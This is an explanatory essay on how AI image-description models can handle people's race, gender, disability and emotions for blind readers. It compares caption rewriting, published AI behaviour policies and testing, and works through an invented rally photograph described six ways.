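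Readers also need to know what they can ask about. A description could end by listing what other details are available, but hearing that list after every picture would soon become tiresome. Remembering readers' preferences may work better. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's latest rules explain how a model should use conversations and memories to infer what a user wants. A reader who always wants skin tone described might then have to say so only once.

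### Rewriting the captions

A developer can change the examples a model learns from, rather than instructing the finished model. They can give annotators new instructions, as when the organisers of a Japanese captioning project banned the word "foreign", or write a new prompt for a model that rewrites captions.

Changing a few captions can have a large effect on what a model writes. Suppose that, for scenes like the one on the railway platform, 60 of 100 captions use "grandmother" and 40 use "woman". If the developer changes 11 of the 60 to "woman", 49 captions will use "grandmother" and 51 will use "woman". A model that fits these captions perfectly and always picks the more likely word will switch from always writing "grandmother" to never writing it. A developer who tested only the model's usual output would probably conclude that the habit had gone. But the model still gives "grandmother"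 a probability of 49 percent, so it would write the word about half the time if it sampled from its probabilities, and a slightly different prompt could bring the word back.

Captions are also a poor way to teach a rule such as "Write 'woman' only if you know", because an image and its caption don't record what the describer knew.

A developer can avoid this by adding the source to the input. The model would then train on images together with their web text, and the target captions would use a category only if the text supports it. Some recaptioning pipelines already give the captioner the web page's title, although Tencent's pipeline told it not to reveal where added facts came from. Captions that did name the source would teach the model to connect a claim with its evidence. Later training could still weaken this habit, so the developer would have to test the finished model as well as the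 captions.

### Writing a policy and testing against it

A behaviour policy is a written account of what a model should do, usually with examples of good and bad answers. It can contain any of the rules above, so the developer still has to choose among them, but writing the policy makes that choice explicit.

The policy can then guide training. Anthropic has written a constitution that states the values it wants its model Claude to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. A model could write several descriptions of the people in a photograph, and a second model could use the policy to choose the best one. In an earlier case, OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse certain questions about people.

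GPT-4V also shows why a developer's test should not count only forbidden statements. A model that never describes people would do well on such a test because it would never guess anyone's gender. The test needs a second measure, such as whether a reader can answer reasonable questions about the person from the description alone.

Rare failures need many test pictures. If a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ pictures is

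$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

which reaches 95 percent at $n = 299$. To check that the rule holds equally for several groups, the developer needs about that many pictures for each group.

Alongside *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI released prompts that outsiders can use to test models against the principles in its policy. The company explains this openness in *Our approach to the Model Spec* by saying that people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does before they can challenge it. That applies as much to the person in a photograph as to the user, but the person in the photograph usually never sees the description.

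Policies are often criticized as too general to settle difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes this criticism of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026, many of which he thinks have obvious answers. A policy on describing people could have the same problem if its only examples were easy ones, such as a slur and a landscape. A developer can avoid this by including harder cases, such as a person in a skirt whose gender nobody has stated, or a man who smiles with tears in his eyes. Even then, the policy describes what the developer wants, which the model may not do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

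### What the published rules cover

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has two rules relevant to people in pictures. One forbids the model from revealing private or sensitive information about people, and adds that what counts as private "depends in part on context". The other forbids hateful content about protected groups, including "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". Neither rule determines whether the model should call a stranger "a woman" or "a person", since neither phrase is hateful or obviously private.

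Under an exception in the same document, the model may reorganise private information that the user has supplied, for example by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and telephone numbers. By the same reasoning, it could read out a name printed under a photograph.

OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override rules at the highest level, while even hints from the context can override "guidelines". This system would suit descriptions of people. A developer could put a ban on demeaning words at the top and make the usual amount of detail a guideline, which an app for blind users could change.

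OpenAI has since revised its rules, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around values that include honesty, human agency and care. In Newsroom America's summary, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, agency means helping people to understand and choose for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of those affected. All three apply to a photograph of a stranger, but they can conflict. Supporting a blind reader's agency is a reason to give more detail, but care for the person shown may be a reason to give less.

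According to the company's release notes, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a revision in August clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. That could matter when a user asks why a frowning stranger is angry. The notes don't mention descriptions of people among the changes.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about faces, but it governs what customers may do with Claude. It prohibits systems that "infer emotions of a natural person, except for medical or safety reasons". It also prohibits using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, but does not list gender, age or disability. An exception covers analysis that people have agreed to, but a stranger in a photograph has not agreed. The policy does not specify how Claude should word a description, and it is unclear whether an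 app that tells a blind user "she looks worried" would count as an emotion recognition system.

Anthropic's constitution is more general. Azar describes it as a move from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles. According to a University of Oxford commentary, its ethical standards overlap with human rights such as privacy, equal treatment and access to information, which are all at stake when a model describes a stranger to a blind reader. But Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document seems to underplay the effects on individuals because Anthropic addresses it to Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also allows for specialised models that "don't fully fit this constitution", so a developer can't assume one set of principles governs every product.

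Google's 2020 rule and Facebook's list of concepts were more concrete than any of these documents, since each determined whether a particular word could appear. But they governed labels and tags, and a ban on the tag "woman" doesn't specify what a model that writes paragraphs should do when the article beside a picture calls someone a woman.

### One photograph, six descriptions

In an invented example, a news site publishes a photograph of a person with dark brown skin and short grey hair sitting in a wheelchair, smiling and holding a microphone. The person wears a yellow jacket, and a banner behind them reads "Lifts at every station". The sentence beside the picture reads "'As a disabled woman, I have waited nine years for a lift,' Dana Okafor told the rally." A blind reader gives a model the page and asks it to describe the picture.

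| Option | Description |
|---|---|
| Leave categories out | "A person holds a microphone in front of a banner that reads 'Lifts at every station'." |
| Visible features only | "A person with dark brown skin and short grey hair sits in a wheelchair, smiling and holding a microphone. They wear a yellow jacket. A banner reads 'Lifts at every station'." |
| Verified and relevant categories | "Dana Okafor, a disabled woman, holds a microphone at a rally for station lifts." |
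| Reader can ask for more | "A person in a wheelchair holds a microphone at a rally. You can ask about their appearance, the banner or the article." |
| Rewritten captions | "A person in a yellow jacket sits in a wheelchair and speaks passionately into a microphone." |
| Policy with training and tests | "A person with dark brown skin and short grey hair sits in a wheelchair, smiling and holding a microphone. A banner reads 'Lifts at every station'. The article quotes Dana Okafor, who calls herself a disabled woman and is probably the person shown." |

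Some of what the model says about people depends on the details of the rule. In this example, the list of banned words includes "wheelchair" because it indicates disability. The rewritten captions leave out race, gender and disability, but the developer forgot to tell the captioner not to guess at feelings, so the model learned to write "passionately". The policy asks for visible features, allows identity language only when its source is given, and requires the model to state any uncertainty.

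| Option | Accuracy | Respect for the depicted person | Equal access for the reader | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave categories out | High, with little to get wrong | Avoids labels but hides her wheelchair, and with it her own stake in the campaign | Poor | Easy, by searching for banned words |
| Visible features only | High if the model sees well | Assigns no category but ignores her own words | Good | Fairly easy, by comparing text and picture |
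| Verified and relevant categories | Depends on whether the quotation belongs to the person shown | Very good if it does | Mixed, with no skin tone, hair or clothes | Hard without the article |
| Reader can ask for more | High if the answers keep the same standard | Depends on the answers | Good for those who ask | Hard, because the questions vary |
| Rewritten captions | Lower, because of "passionately" | Fair | Fair | Easy for the captions, harder for the model |
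| Policy with training and tests | High, and open about doubt | Very good | Very good, but slow to hear | Moderate, with a test for each rule |

The description that leaves out the wheelchair is the worst, even though it is true. A sighted reader sees at once why the speaker cares about lifts, while a blind reader has to learn it from the article. Leaving it out also doesn't benefit Okafor, who publicly described herself as disabled.

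Using her own words is more respectful, but the article doesn't say that she is the person in the picture. If the photograph shows another speaker, the model has confidently given a stranger the wrong name, gender and perhaps disability. Verification therefore has to link the facts to the person in the picture, and a caption naming that person does this better than a nearby quotation.

The policy's description rates well partly because it borrows from the other options, but at 43 words it is nearly three times as long as Cooper Hewitt allows for alt text. A reader going through thirty pictures might prefer the short version with an offer of more detail. The ratings also hold only if each model follows its rule, which would have to be tested.

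Without the article, the ranking would change. The model that relies on verified categories would have no name, gender or disability to report, so its description would be almost the same as one written under the rule about visible features. If the reader then asked whether the speaker was Black, the most either model could honestly do is repeat that the person has dark brown skin.
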